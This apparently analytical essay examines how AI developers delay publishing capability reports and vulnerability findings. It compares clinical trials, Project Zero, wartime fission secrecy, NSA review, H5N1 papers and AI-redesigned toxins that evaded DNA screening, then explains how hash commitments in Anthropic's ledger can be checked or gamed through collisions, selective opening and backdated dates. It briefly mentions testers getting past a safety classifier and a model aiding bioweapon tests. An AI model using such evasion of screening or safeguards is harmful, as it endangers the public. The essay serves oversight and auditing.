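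Sponsors have had little reason to fear punishment. Before adjustment for inflation, the FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each day that a violation continues beyond 30 days after a formal notice. It sent its first such notice in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than four years after the detailed rule took effect. By the middle of 2024 it had published fewer than ten notices and announced no fines. The NIH can withhold grants, but the inspector general found that it had kept funding researchers who had not submitted their results.

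### How registration reveals missing results

Researchers could calculate these rates only because sponsors have to register their trials. US law requires them to do so within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before anyone enrolled. A register entry names the sponsor, describes what the trial will measure and gives an expected completion date. The sponsor must provide this information before it knows whether the results will be favourable.

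Once a sponsor registers a trial, it cannot hide a disappointing result by never mentioning the trial. Goldacre's group at the University of Oxford runs the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that lists overdue trials by name and sponsor. A sponsor can still postpone the deadline by entering a later completion date, but the register keeps earlier versions of each entry, so the change is visible.

Registration also helps outsiders notice when a published report is incomplete. For the *COMPare* project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes that the researchers had said in advance they would measure. Only nine trials reported those outcomes correctly, while the others left some out or added new ones without saying so. All 67 trials had been published, so counting missing reports would not have revealed these problems.

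No comparable register exists for tests of restricted models. A developer can run 50 tests of a model and publish 30 without outsiders knowing about the other 20. It could fix this without revealing anything dangerous by publishing a list of planned tests, with a reporting deadline for each, before it runs them. Some titles would have to be vague, especially for tests involving biological weapons, but outsiders could still use the list to ask for the results later.

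### Who holds the information on the due date

When a Project Zero deadline arrives, the vendor would benefit from silence, but the researcher has the report on the flaw and wants to publish it. In a clinical trial, the sponsor both holds the results and may benefit from silence. The flaw therefore becomes public even without outside pressure, but the trial results may not.

A restricted model's developer can be in either position, depending on the information.

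| Information | Who can publish it on the due date | Who benefits most from delay | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw the developer found in another organisation's software | The developer | The software's vendor | Project Zero |
| What the model can do, and how it behaved in tests | The developer | The developer | A trial sponsor |
| A flaw a partner found in its own product | The partner | The partner | A trial sponsor |
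| A flaw an outside researcher found in the developer's product | The researcher | The developer | Project Zero, with the developer as the vendor |

Most of the flaws found through Project Glasswing belong in the third row if partners mainly scanned their own products. A partner that finds a flaw in its own product is both the finder and the vendor, so nobody outside the company has a report to publish or a deadline to enforce. Anthropic may not know about the flaw either.

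Vendors sometimes volunteer to publish reports about flaws in their own products. From 1 December 2026, Google will automatically publish any newly submitted report for which it pays a researcher at least $10,000 under its main reward programme, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. This is more open than most vendors are, but Google still decides how much to pay and when to fix the flaw, and the policy doesn't cover flaws it leaves unfixed.

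The difference between Project Zero and trial sponsors has other causes too. Project Zero is a single team of specialists whose reputation depends on what it publishes, while trial sponsors include thousands of organisations, many of which gain nothing from filling in a government form. A comparison within one field is therefore the fairest test of who should control the date, and Project Zero's own experience comes close to one. The same kind of researchers reported the same kind of flaws before and after vendors lost control of the date, and fixes came much faster afterwards. Although this evidence is about patches and comes from a team with an interest in defending its policy, it supports the same conclusion.

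For disclosure to happen, the finder must want to publish the information as well as hold it. OpenAI, like Project Zero, finds flaws in other companies' software, but its 2025 policy sets no disclosure date by default. Anthropic sets a date but allows itself to move it, as it did in November for serious flaws that were already overdue. Such developers have less reason than the software's vendor to stay silent, but they depend on the goodwill of maintainers and may sell products to the same vendors.

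### A rough starting estimate

Suppose a developer gives a restricted model to selected companies and promises to publish a report on the model's capabilities within 90 days. It also promises to publish 20 documents, each describing a flaw in another party's software, within 90 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainer. It has already reported all 20 flaws. An observer who knows nothing else about the developer wants to estimate how much of this the developer will publish.

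The capability report resembles a trial result, so the observer can start by estimating a 41% chance that it will be published on time and a 64% chance that it will be published at all. If the date passes with no report, the observer should lower the 64% estimate. In the Lancet study, sponsors missed the deadline for 2,487 trials and had submitted results for 964 of them (39%) by the end of the study. The 39% is somewhat too low as an estimate for late reports, because some of the trials had only just become overdue and their sponsors may have reported later.

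For the 20 flaws, the observer has to judge how closely the developer resembles Project Zero, which kept to its schedule 99.5% of the time and eventually published the rest. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 75% chance that the developer will be as punctual as Project Zero and a 25% chance that it will behave like a typical trial sponsor.

- **On time:** 0.75 × 99.5% + 0.25 × 41% ≈ 85%, or 17 of the 20 documents.
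- **At any time:** 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 64% = 91%, or about 18 of the 20.

The figure of 17 is an average of two very different outcomes. If the developer is like Project Zero, all 20 documents will probably appear on time, but if it is like a trial sponsor, only about 8 will. The first few deadlines should show which is more likely, so the observer should revise the 75% estimate after each one.

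The starting figure for the capability report could be too high, because trial sponsors have a weakly enforced legal duty to report, while the developer in this example has made only a voluntary promise. The developer may also never have written such a report before, and sponsors with little experience did badly. The figure could instead be too low, because companies did better than other sponsors, and journalists are much more likely to notice a missing report on a famous AI model than a missing trial result. A developer can also satisfy a loosely worded promise with a short blog post, whereas a trial sponsor has to fill in standard tables.

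The observer can then adjust the estimate using evidence from AI companies. Of the three earlier promises with a clear due date, the companies apparently kept one on time and the other two late. If the observer gives the trial figures the same weight as ten AI promises, the chance of publication on time becomes (4.1 + 1) ÷ 13, or 39%, and the chance of publication at any time becomes (6.4 + 3) ÷ 13, or 72%. The weight of ten is a judgement, and three well-known cases are a poor sample. An observer who thinks clinical trials have little in common with AI could use a weight of two, which gives 36% and 86%. With either weight, the developer will probably miss the deadline but is more likely to publish late than never.

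## Comparing with delayed publication in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology

Standing rules set disclosure deadlines for thousands of software flaws and trial results. Scientists have also held back individual discoveries because they feared how others would use them, and they usually had to work out the terms of the delay as they went. Nuclear physicists did this from 1939, cryptographers in the 1970s and 1980s, and biologists in 2011 and again from 2023.

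### Fission research, 1939 to 1946

Years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split, the physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear chain reactions, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought Szilard's reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he was then considering.

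News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard tried again. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission released neutrons. He said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Weeks passed without one, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

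Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working with others at Columbia University, had found the same thing and sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review*. Fermi opposed secrecy but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would hold them until it was certain that printing would do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in four countries would get copies, and the journals' records would show who had made each discovery first.

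Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science and feared that rivals would publish anyway and take the credit and the money his group needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees with no authority over anyone. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington already had the key result. The US government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a single letter in *Physical Review*. Weart's account is more convincing because it draws on the cables and on the French physicists' own recollections.

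On 22 April, Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it. American laboratories and two prominent British physicists had backed the plan to delay publication, but the refusal of Joliot's group was enough to end it.

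Some physicists still withheld papers on their own. In February 1940 Szilard sent *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it yet. Columbia withheld Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and is therefore a good material for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough heavy water, the rare substance they tried instead. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best evidence that the secrecy did some good, because Fermi's figure would have corrected a mistake the Germans made.

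In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that journal editors send him any fission paper they had doubts about publishing. He usually circulated it among a small committee of physicists, then told the editor whether to print it. The scheme was voluntary, and it worked partly because Germany was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Breit also told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This met one of Joliot's objections, since authors could now delay publication without losing credit.

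Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and two colleagues submitted the first report of plutonium on 28 January 1941, and a paper confirming the discovery followed in March. *Physical Review* printed both in April 1946. A note in *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) records the date of receipt and that the authors voluntarily withheld the letter until the end of the war.

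By then the war had been over for about seven months. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters that help explain the wait. On 5 March 1946 the journal's editor, John Tate, sent 18 withheld papers to be printed and gave the president of the American Physical Society, Edward Condon, a chance to stop them. Condon took three weeks to reply. He saw no useful purpose in further delay, but suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman answered that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, but advised Tate to consult another official. The surviving letters do not show whether Tate did. Apparently nobody had decided in advance who would approve publication, so Tate had to find out by letter.

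### Cryptography in the United States and Britain

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and in the 1970s it began to worry about what university researchers were publishing. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two early clashes. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently on his own initiative, warned an engineering society that presenting papers on cryptography might break the law. The society went ahead, and the government took no action. The following spring, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret. The order had no end date and gave no reasons. The office withdrew it in June 1978 after protests.

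A study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer then designed a voluntary system. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three. Authors and journals could ignore the outcome.

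By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two. Wallerstein reports that all parties were satisfied with how these two cases ended, but does not say whether the authors cut anything. The figures may be less reassuring than they look, because an author who expected trouble could choose not to submit the paper. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented from its report because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* took a similar view. The NSA was also unhappy, because it thought a major breakthrough might be published while the agency was still reading it.

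The National Science Foundation, which paid for much of this research, put a stricter rule in one of its grants. The researcher had to hold back any result that might need to be classified while officials reviewed it, for up to 60 days. If the officials missed that deadline, the researcher no longer had to wait. Under a developer's promise, by contrast, the information normally stays secret if the deadline passes and nobody acts.

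Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a much larger discovery secret for much longer. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. American academics who knew nothing of this work published equivalent methods from 1976. GCHQ did not reveal its own until December 1997, two decades after the equivalent methods became public. Outsiders could not press the agency to publish its work because they did not know the work existed.

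### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The journals *Science* and *Nature* planned to publish the results. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended removing key details from both papers. The original plan was to give the full versions only to selected scientists, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

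The recommendation was not binding, but both journals delayed the papers, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle to the cuts, provided the government set up a way to share the missing details. Neither journal printed a redacted version.

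The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The reasons NIH gave include clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and security information. Outsiders could therefore see how the board had voted but not all the evidence that had changed its mind.

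CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that when the NIH's director accepted the board's recommendation in April to publish both papers, the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

In January 2012, flu researchers had also announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. When the 60 days ran out, they agreed to give governments more time to write guidelines, according to Patexia's *Research on altered H5N1 virus uncensored*. They ended the pause in January 2013, after about a year. The pause applied to experiments rather than publication, but it shows that a fixed deadline can be missed when it depends on government decisions that nobody can schedule.

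### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to catch requests for dangerous genes. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins such as ricin so that some of this software missed them. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, lists an internal report on the problem dated 27 October 2023. *Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025, 706 days later.

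Microsoft's chief scientific officer writes in *When AI Meets Biology* that the researchers worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to develop patches for the screening software, and delayed public disclosure until the protections were in place and widely adopted.

The figure of 706 days overstates how long the public waited, because the team released a preprint in December 2024. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, described the weakness and reported that the patched tools caught, on average, 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work. Publishing while the tools still missed about 3% of these proteins was a sensible compromise, but it meant that the danger remained even with "protections in place".

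The most sensitive data and code are still not public. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access. Researchers who want the material give their name, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Those approved sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS grades the material by how dangerous it is. The rules provide for releasing it when the risk falls and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

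Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment so that the programme would not depend on yearly funding. This protects the archive if Microsoft loses interest, but it means that the research team's employer funds the organisation that controls access. IBBIS staff have also co-written research with the team. IBBIS is a more independent custodian than Microsoft would be, but not a fully independent one.

The condition for releasing the data is also vague, and the risk may not fall steadily. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone could evade the patched software by ordering a redesigned gene in short pieces. Two of the four tools reliably caught pieces as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. However, all four work largely by comparing orders with known dangerous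 sequences. If AI design tools become able to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, this kind of screening will fail. The patches that made it reasonable to publish in 2025 may therefore no longer work in 2030.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided on the delay | Record made at the time | What ended the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium papers | The authors, during a voluntary scheme run by physicists | The journal's date of receipt | The end of the war, then the editor's decision | Just over 5 years |
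| NSA review of cryptography papers | Authors and journals, on the NSA's advice | The manuscript, sent to the NSA and a journal together | The end of the review | Not reported; one research grant set a limit of 60 days |
| British public-key methods | GCHQ | Internal papers | GCHQ's decision | 23 to 27 years |
| Bird-flu papers | The journals, on the NSABB's advice; for one paper, also the Dutch government | The submitted manuscripts and a public recommendation | A second vote by the NSABB and, for one paper, Dutch permission | About 4 and 6 months from the first recommendation |
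| AI-designed proteins | The researchers, after consulting others | A dated internal report | Wide adoption of patches | 13 months to the preprint and 23 to the full paper; some data still restricted |

The table includes only secrets that eventually came out. Someone compiling it in 1990 would have unknowingly left out the British discovery. These cases can therefore show how delayed publication works, but not how often it happens.

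### What AI developers could copy

A developer could borrow the physicists' practice of depositing a dated paper with someone else. On the day it launches a restricted model, it would give the full capability report to a journal, a university or a public safety institute, and announce the deposit. The announcement matters because the public didn't know the physicists' papers existed, so depositing them mainly protected the authors' claim to have been first. The custodian should also keep the original version, since authors may revise a paper while they wait, as both bird-flu teams did. A hash commitment can show that a document existed on a certain date, but it doesn't give anyone else a copy to release.

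Letting an outside body decide when a developer should delay publication would help less than these cases suggest, unless that body could also order publication. In most of these cases, the researchers wanted to publish and other people asked them to wait, so the researchers' own ambition led them to publish once the objection was gone. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued for publication, and APS News quotes Tate's report that the physicists whose papers were withheld all favoured it. An AI developer may welcome the delay. If the outside body can only advise it to wait, the report may stay unpublished after the body withdraws its advice.

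GCHQ's secrecy is the closest comparison to that of a developer using a model only internally. GCHQ made the discovery, held the only record of it and decided when to disclose it, with little to gain from doing so. It stayed silent for two decades after the main reason for secrecy had gone. AI companies have more leaks, staff turnover and journalists watching them, so they would probably not stay silent as long. But nothing in the British arrangement would have forced GCHQ to publish, and outsiders should not expect a similar arrangement at a company to work better.

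The event that ends the secrecy should be one that outsiders can see, such as the end of a war. Wide adoption of patches is harder to observe. Weisskopf's cable would have kept papers secret until publication was certain to be harmless, a condition that might never have been met for any of them. Someone must also have the job of acting on the event when it happens, as the plutonium papers show.

A developer could combine the best parts of these arrangements. It might promise to publish a report once maintainers have patched a listed group of flaws, or on 1 June 2027 if that comes sooner. A named custodian could extend the date once, by up to 60 days, and would have to publish its reason. Without an extension, the custodian would release its copy on 1 June. No earlier case had all of these terms, so there is no record of how well they would work together, but each would fix a problem that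 delayed or weakened an earlier arrangement.

### Competition and results that age quickly

Joliot's refusal shows how hard it is for rivals to keep a shared secret. In early 1939 only his group and Columbia's were doing that kind of experiment, and they still could not agree. Many more organisations are building advanced AI models. Once one of them publishes an attack method, an observer can fairly ask the others to stop withholding it.

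Commercial rivalry also weakens the physicists' main remedy, the journal's date of receipt. That date could restore a scientist's credit five years later, and Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. But developers have a reason to delay bad news that a dated deposit doesn't remove, because customers who read about a model's faults may leave for a competitor.

AI results also lose their value faster. The discovery of plutonium was still important in 1946, but a report on a model is most useful while people are using that model or deciding whether to. A six-month delay from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 would have ended in October, when Anthropic was already offering its successor. A delay as long as the one before the *Science* paper on proteins would last until March 2028, and one as long as the plutonium delay would last until the middle of 2031. By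 then the report would mostly interest historians. The developer would have kept its promise to publish, but no customer would have had the information while choosing or using the model.

Developers should publish test results and incident reports within weeks where they can, even if they hold back attack methods for much longer because those lose their usefulness more slowly.

### Material that may never be safe to publish

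Some people argue that certain information should have no publication date, because a mistaken delay can be ended later but nobody can take back a recipe for a dangerous virus once it is public. The danger can also grow as other tools improve, so data that looks harmless today could help someone with a better model in ten years. When researchers further trained an AI model called Evo 2 on the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity.

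Information may also stay secret for a long time because the systems it protects remain in use for a long time. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the NSA was designing codes and equipment for use until 2030, while some machines still in service dated from soon after the Second World War. Publishing the theory behind the new equipment could have shortened the useful life of the older machines.

The main argument against secrecy is that defenders need the information too. In the bird-flu case, the NSABB and the NIH concluded that the findings would help people who monitor the virus. Patexia reports that the World Health Organization also feared that censorship would make countries such as Indonesia less willing to share virus samples. Permanent secrecy also hides mistakes, because nobody outside can repeat the work. And it may protect nothing, since someone else can make the same discovery,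 as the American cryptographers did.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the findings can be published without the dangerous details. The protein researchers reported publicly that the screening had failed, how much the patches helped and how many designs still got through, but let only approved scientists see the sequences. AI developers can usually do the same. They can report how often testers got past a classifier without printing the prompts that worked, or that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon without repeating what it said.

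Separation is harder when the finding itself is the secret. In 1940, just knowing that carbon would work in a reactor might have saved the Germans years. A developer that discovers an unexpectedly easy route to a weapon could have good reason not to publish even a summary. It should then tell a government body that can act on the information, and it should not promise the public a report it does not intend to publish. For less extreme material, a developer can state at launch which categories it will never release and who outside the company may inspect them. Observers can then judge the rest of its promise without waiting for documents it never planned to release.

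## Proving that a later publication matches what was held earlier

A developer that publishes a report after six months of secrecy could have rewritten it in the meantime. It might have softened a warning or added a later result. With a hash commitment, the developer can show that it changed nothing, without revealing the report early. But the method cannot make the developer publish the report, and it does not show that the report is true.

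### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a public procedure that converts any file into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. To commit to a secret document m, the developer computes C = H(m), where H is the hash function, and publishes C today. When it later publishes m, anyone can compute H(m) and check whether it equals C. If it does, the developer has published the exact document it committed to.

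The method of publishing a document's hash first and the document later needs two properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying AI models, calls hiding and binding. Hiding means that the hash reveals nothing about the document. Binding means that the developer cannot produce two documents with the same hash. Without binding, the developer could write an alarming report and a reassuring one, publish the hash they share, and decide months later which to reveal.

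When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview in April, they published 15 hash commitments, seven for written reports on software flaws and eight for proof-of-concept exploits, which are code that demonstrates an attack. They used SHA3-224, a hash function in the SHA-3 family that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2015. Its hashes are 224 bits long, or 56 hexadecimal digits.

Their explanation of why the method is binding is slightly wrong. They rely on preimage resistance, which means that nobody can work back from a hash to a document that produces it, and argue that "for similar reasons" they could not later reveal a different document. That covers a developer who commits to one document and later wants to replace it. But a developer who plans to cheat can choose both documents before publishing anything, which is easier than finding a second document to match a hash already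 published. The method's binding property therefore depends on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding any two documents with the same hash.

Finding any two documents with the same hash is easier than finding one that matches a particular document. Birthdays work the same way. In a group of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday, but you would have to ask 253 people to have the same odds of finding someone who shares one particular person's birthday. Similarly, k documents form about k²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching if the hash is n bits long, so a match becomes likely once k reaches roughly the square root of 2ⁿ. A cheat could generate enough versions of a report by machine, for instance by choosing between two equivalent wordings in each of 112 places.

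| Hash | Attempts needed to match a given hash | Attempts needed to find any matching pair |
|---|---|---|
| SHA3-224 (April hashes) | About 2²²⁴ | About 2¹¹² |
| SHA3-512 (disclosure ledger) | About 2⁵¹² | About 2²⁵⁶ |
| First 12 digits of a hash only | About 2⁴⁸ | About 2²⁴ |

No published attack on the full SHA-3 functions is faster than trying documents one after another. At a billion billion attempts a second, 2¹¹² attempts would take about 165 million years, so the April hashes are binding in practice.

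Anthropic abbreviates each ledger hash to its first 12 digits on the front page of its dashboard, so observers should save the full hash. An ordinary laptop could find two documents whose hashes start with the same 12 digits in under a minute, since the search takes only about 2²⁴ (17 million) attempts.

### Why short answers need a random string

A hash doesn't hide a document that outsiders can guess. Suppose, for example, that a developer commits to a one-word document, "yes" or "no", stating whether its model helped a novice plan a biological attack. An observer can hash both words and see which result matches C. A test score between 0.0% and 100.0% is hardly safer, because it has only 1,001 possible values.

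The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string, r, and publishing C = H(r, m). If r is 256 bits long, an observer testing the guess "yes" has to try up to 2²⁵⁶ strings. The developer keeps r secret until it publishes r and m together.

The developer should also fix the length of r in advance. Otherwise it could later move the boundary between r and m. For example, it could split "7f10 incidents" into "7f" and "10 incidents" or into "7f1" and "0 incidents", and the hash would be the same. Using a random string also gives the developer a new excuse, because it can say it has lost r, and without r nobody can check a short answer against C.

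Carlini and colleagues do not mention a random string, and Anthropic's list of its ledger fields does not include one. Exploit code and long technical descriptions hardly need one, because even someone who learned of the flaw could not reproduce the exact text, but a ledger of test scores would need one for every entry.

### Checking an entry in Anthropic's ledger

Each hash in the disclosure ledger is computed from a record of one finding. According to Anthropic (2026), the record is in canonical JSON, a text format for labelled data, with the labels in a fixed order, no spaces between items, and the text stored as UTF-8, the usual encoding. Without these rules, two people could record the same facts in a different order and get different hashes.

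| Contents of the record | What an outsider can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Project, exact version of the code, location of the flaw | The project's public source code |
| Description, technical details, steps to reproduce the flaw | The result of repeating the steps on the old version |
| Severity according to Claude and to the outside firm | Later ratings on the finding's public page |
| SHA-256 hash of the proof-of-concept file | The file itself, if anyone publishes it |
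| Times of creation and discovery | The discovery date in the ledger, which Anthropic itself supplies |
| Identifier, title and type of bug | The finding's public page |

An observer can check an entry in five steps:

1. While the finding is still secret, save its full hash and note the date.
2. When Anthropic publishes a page for the finding, download the preimage, which is the JSON record itself.
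3. Compute the file's SHA3-512 hash. With the free program OpenSSL, the command is `openssl dgst -sha3-512` followed by the file's name.
4. Compare all 128 digits with the hash saved in the first step, not with the one now on the page.
5. Read the record and note any field that contains only "null".

The last step is easy to skip. Anthropic writes "null" for anything it did not know or commit to when it computed the hash, so a record with no description, technical details or reproduction steps would pass the first four steps while committing the company to almost nothing.

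A mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated. A text editor may have added a line break at the end of the file. Some titles in the ledger contain arrows, which one program stores directly and another as an escape code. The software that computes the hash can also be faulty. *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms*, by Mouha and Celi, describes a flaw in code that the designers of SHA-3 had released. Before accusing a developer, an observer should restore the canonical form and repeat the check with two unrelated, up-to-date programs.

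The record and the public page can also differ for good reasons. An outside firm may revise a severity rating after Anthropic has computed the hash, in which case the page shows the new rating beside the original. Anthropic may also rename a type of bug.

The record contains a hash of the exploit rather than the exploit itself, so one commitment is nested inside another. Anthropic can publish the record, keep the attack code secret, and still show later exactly which file it had.

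The April hashes need a separate check. They use a different hash function and cover the original reports and exploits, so none would match a ledger entry, even for the same flaw. An observer can test an April hash only against the file that Carlini and colleagues hashed.

### What a match leaves unproven

A match does not show that a document is true. A developer can hash a report that overstates a test score, publish the same report a year later, and pass the check. In a footnote to the April post, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Anyone can rule out literally empty files, because an empty file always has the same SHA3-224 hash, beginning 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 begins that way. But the hash of a file containing one meaningless word would look no different from the hash of a real report.

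Once a document describing a software flaw is public, outsiders can test the claim by trying the attack on an old version of the program. The hash adds only evidence about when the developer had the document. Outsiders cannot repeat a capability test without access to the model. A matching hash shows them that the developer has kept to its original account, but that account may have been wrong from the start. A hash also cannot show that the model found a flaw without human help.

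The ledger's commitment date is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its *Disclosure ledger* that once an outside firm had validated a finding, its hash was "published immediately as proof of possession". On the dashboard of 22 May, which survives in an unofficial copy, Anthropic described the ledger as a way to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". By November, Anthropic had replaced that claim with a warning that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash.

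The gap between validating a finding and listing it could be as long as three months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that the ledger had received only two bulk updates, on 22 May and in late August. If so, Anthropic cannot have listed findings as soon as firms validated them in June or July.

Suppose an entry first appears on 26 August with a commitment date of 10 June, and the software's maintainer released a patch on 1 August. If the record published later matches the entry's hash, that proves Anthropic had the record by 26 August, but by then anyone could have written it by studying the patch. This problem arises in practice. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic may well have discovered those flaws independently, but a hash that appears after the patch cannot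 prove that it did.

### Opening only the right prediction

A developer can also mislead people with genuine hashes. Suppose that on 1 March 2030 a developer claims it can predict whether each of three rivals will release a comparable model by the end of the year. The developer writes a prediction for each of the eight (2 × 2 × 2) possible outcomes, adds a different random string to each, and publishes the eight hashes.

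| Hash | Rival A | Rival B | Rival C | Opened in January 2031? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 8 | No | No | No | No |

Suppose a developer publishes eight hashes, one for each possible combination of which rivals, A, B and C, will release their models. A and C release theirs and B does not. The developer reveals the prediction behind hash 3, and everyone can confirm that it wrote this correct prediction ten months earlier. A reader who doesn't know about the other seven hashes will credit the developer with foresight, when one of the eight predictions had to be correct. The developer could also publish the hashes in eight different places so that nobody sees them together. Each extra yes-or-no question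 doubles the number of hashes, so ten questions need 1,024.

This trick would not work well for software flaws, because nobody can write a working exploit for every flaw that might exist. But a developer can use a milder version with a ledger of flaws by committing to every candidate, revealing the ones that turn out to be real and important, and withdrawing the rest. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries among the 2,736 in the ledger, about 9%.

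If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, readers see only the hash and the commitment date. They can count such entries but cannot learn what, if anything, was wrong with them. When Anthropic edits a finding's details, it withdraws the old entry and adds a new one with a new hash. Outsiders cannot tell whether the edit corrected a spelling or reversed a conclusion unless they see both versions.

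If a developer recorded eight predictions so that it could later reveal only the correct one, a duty to open every entry would expose the seven wrong ones. This duty is harder to meet for software flaws and attack methods. Some entries may be too dangerous to open for years, and a developer that misses the deadline for one can always cite safety.

Opening a random sample to someone outside the company is a useful compromise. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking how a company trained a model, selects the parts to check at random after the company has posted its commitments, so the company cannot prepare good evidence for just those parts. Suppose a developer has published 200 hashes and 20 of them cover worthless documents. A reviewer who picks 20 entries at random has about an 89% chance of catching at least one worthless document. The proposal also depends on the company keeping the underlying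 evidence available. A disclosure ledger has the same requirement, because a developer that deletes a file can never show that it matches the published hash.

### Timestamps, archived copies and public logs

Observers who don't want to rely on the developer's dates need a date from someone else. A timestamping service can sign a hash of a document together with the current time, without seeing the document. Using two unrelated services makes backdating much harder, because both would have to cooperate. However, a timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain day. The developer may have had it for a year already, so a timestamp cannot show how long the developer withheld bad news.

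Outsiders can create dated evidence themselves. On 23 May 2026, the day after the ledger opened, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle copied Anthropic's totals into a message to oss-security, a public mailing list, and noted that the ledger had 1,611 entries. Anthropic does not control the list's archive, so the message is good evidence of the totals on that day. But it does not include the hashes, so it cannot prove that any particular entry was in the ledger then.

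At the end of each dashboard update, Anthropic publishes a SHA3-512 hash of the machine-readable data behind the page. Anyone who saves the data and posts the one-line hash to a dated archive can later prove what the whole ledger contained. Two saved copies may show different dates for innocent reasons. After its August update, the company switched from Pacific Time to UTC, which moved some dates a day later. It also replaced the date it had reported a finding to its internal tracker with the date it had "discovered or logged" the finding, which can be earlier.

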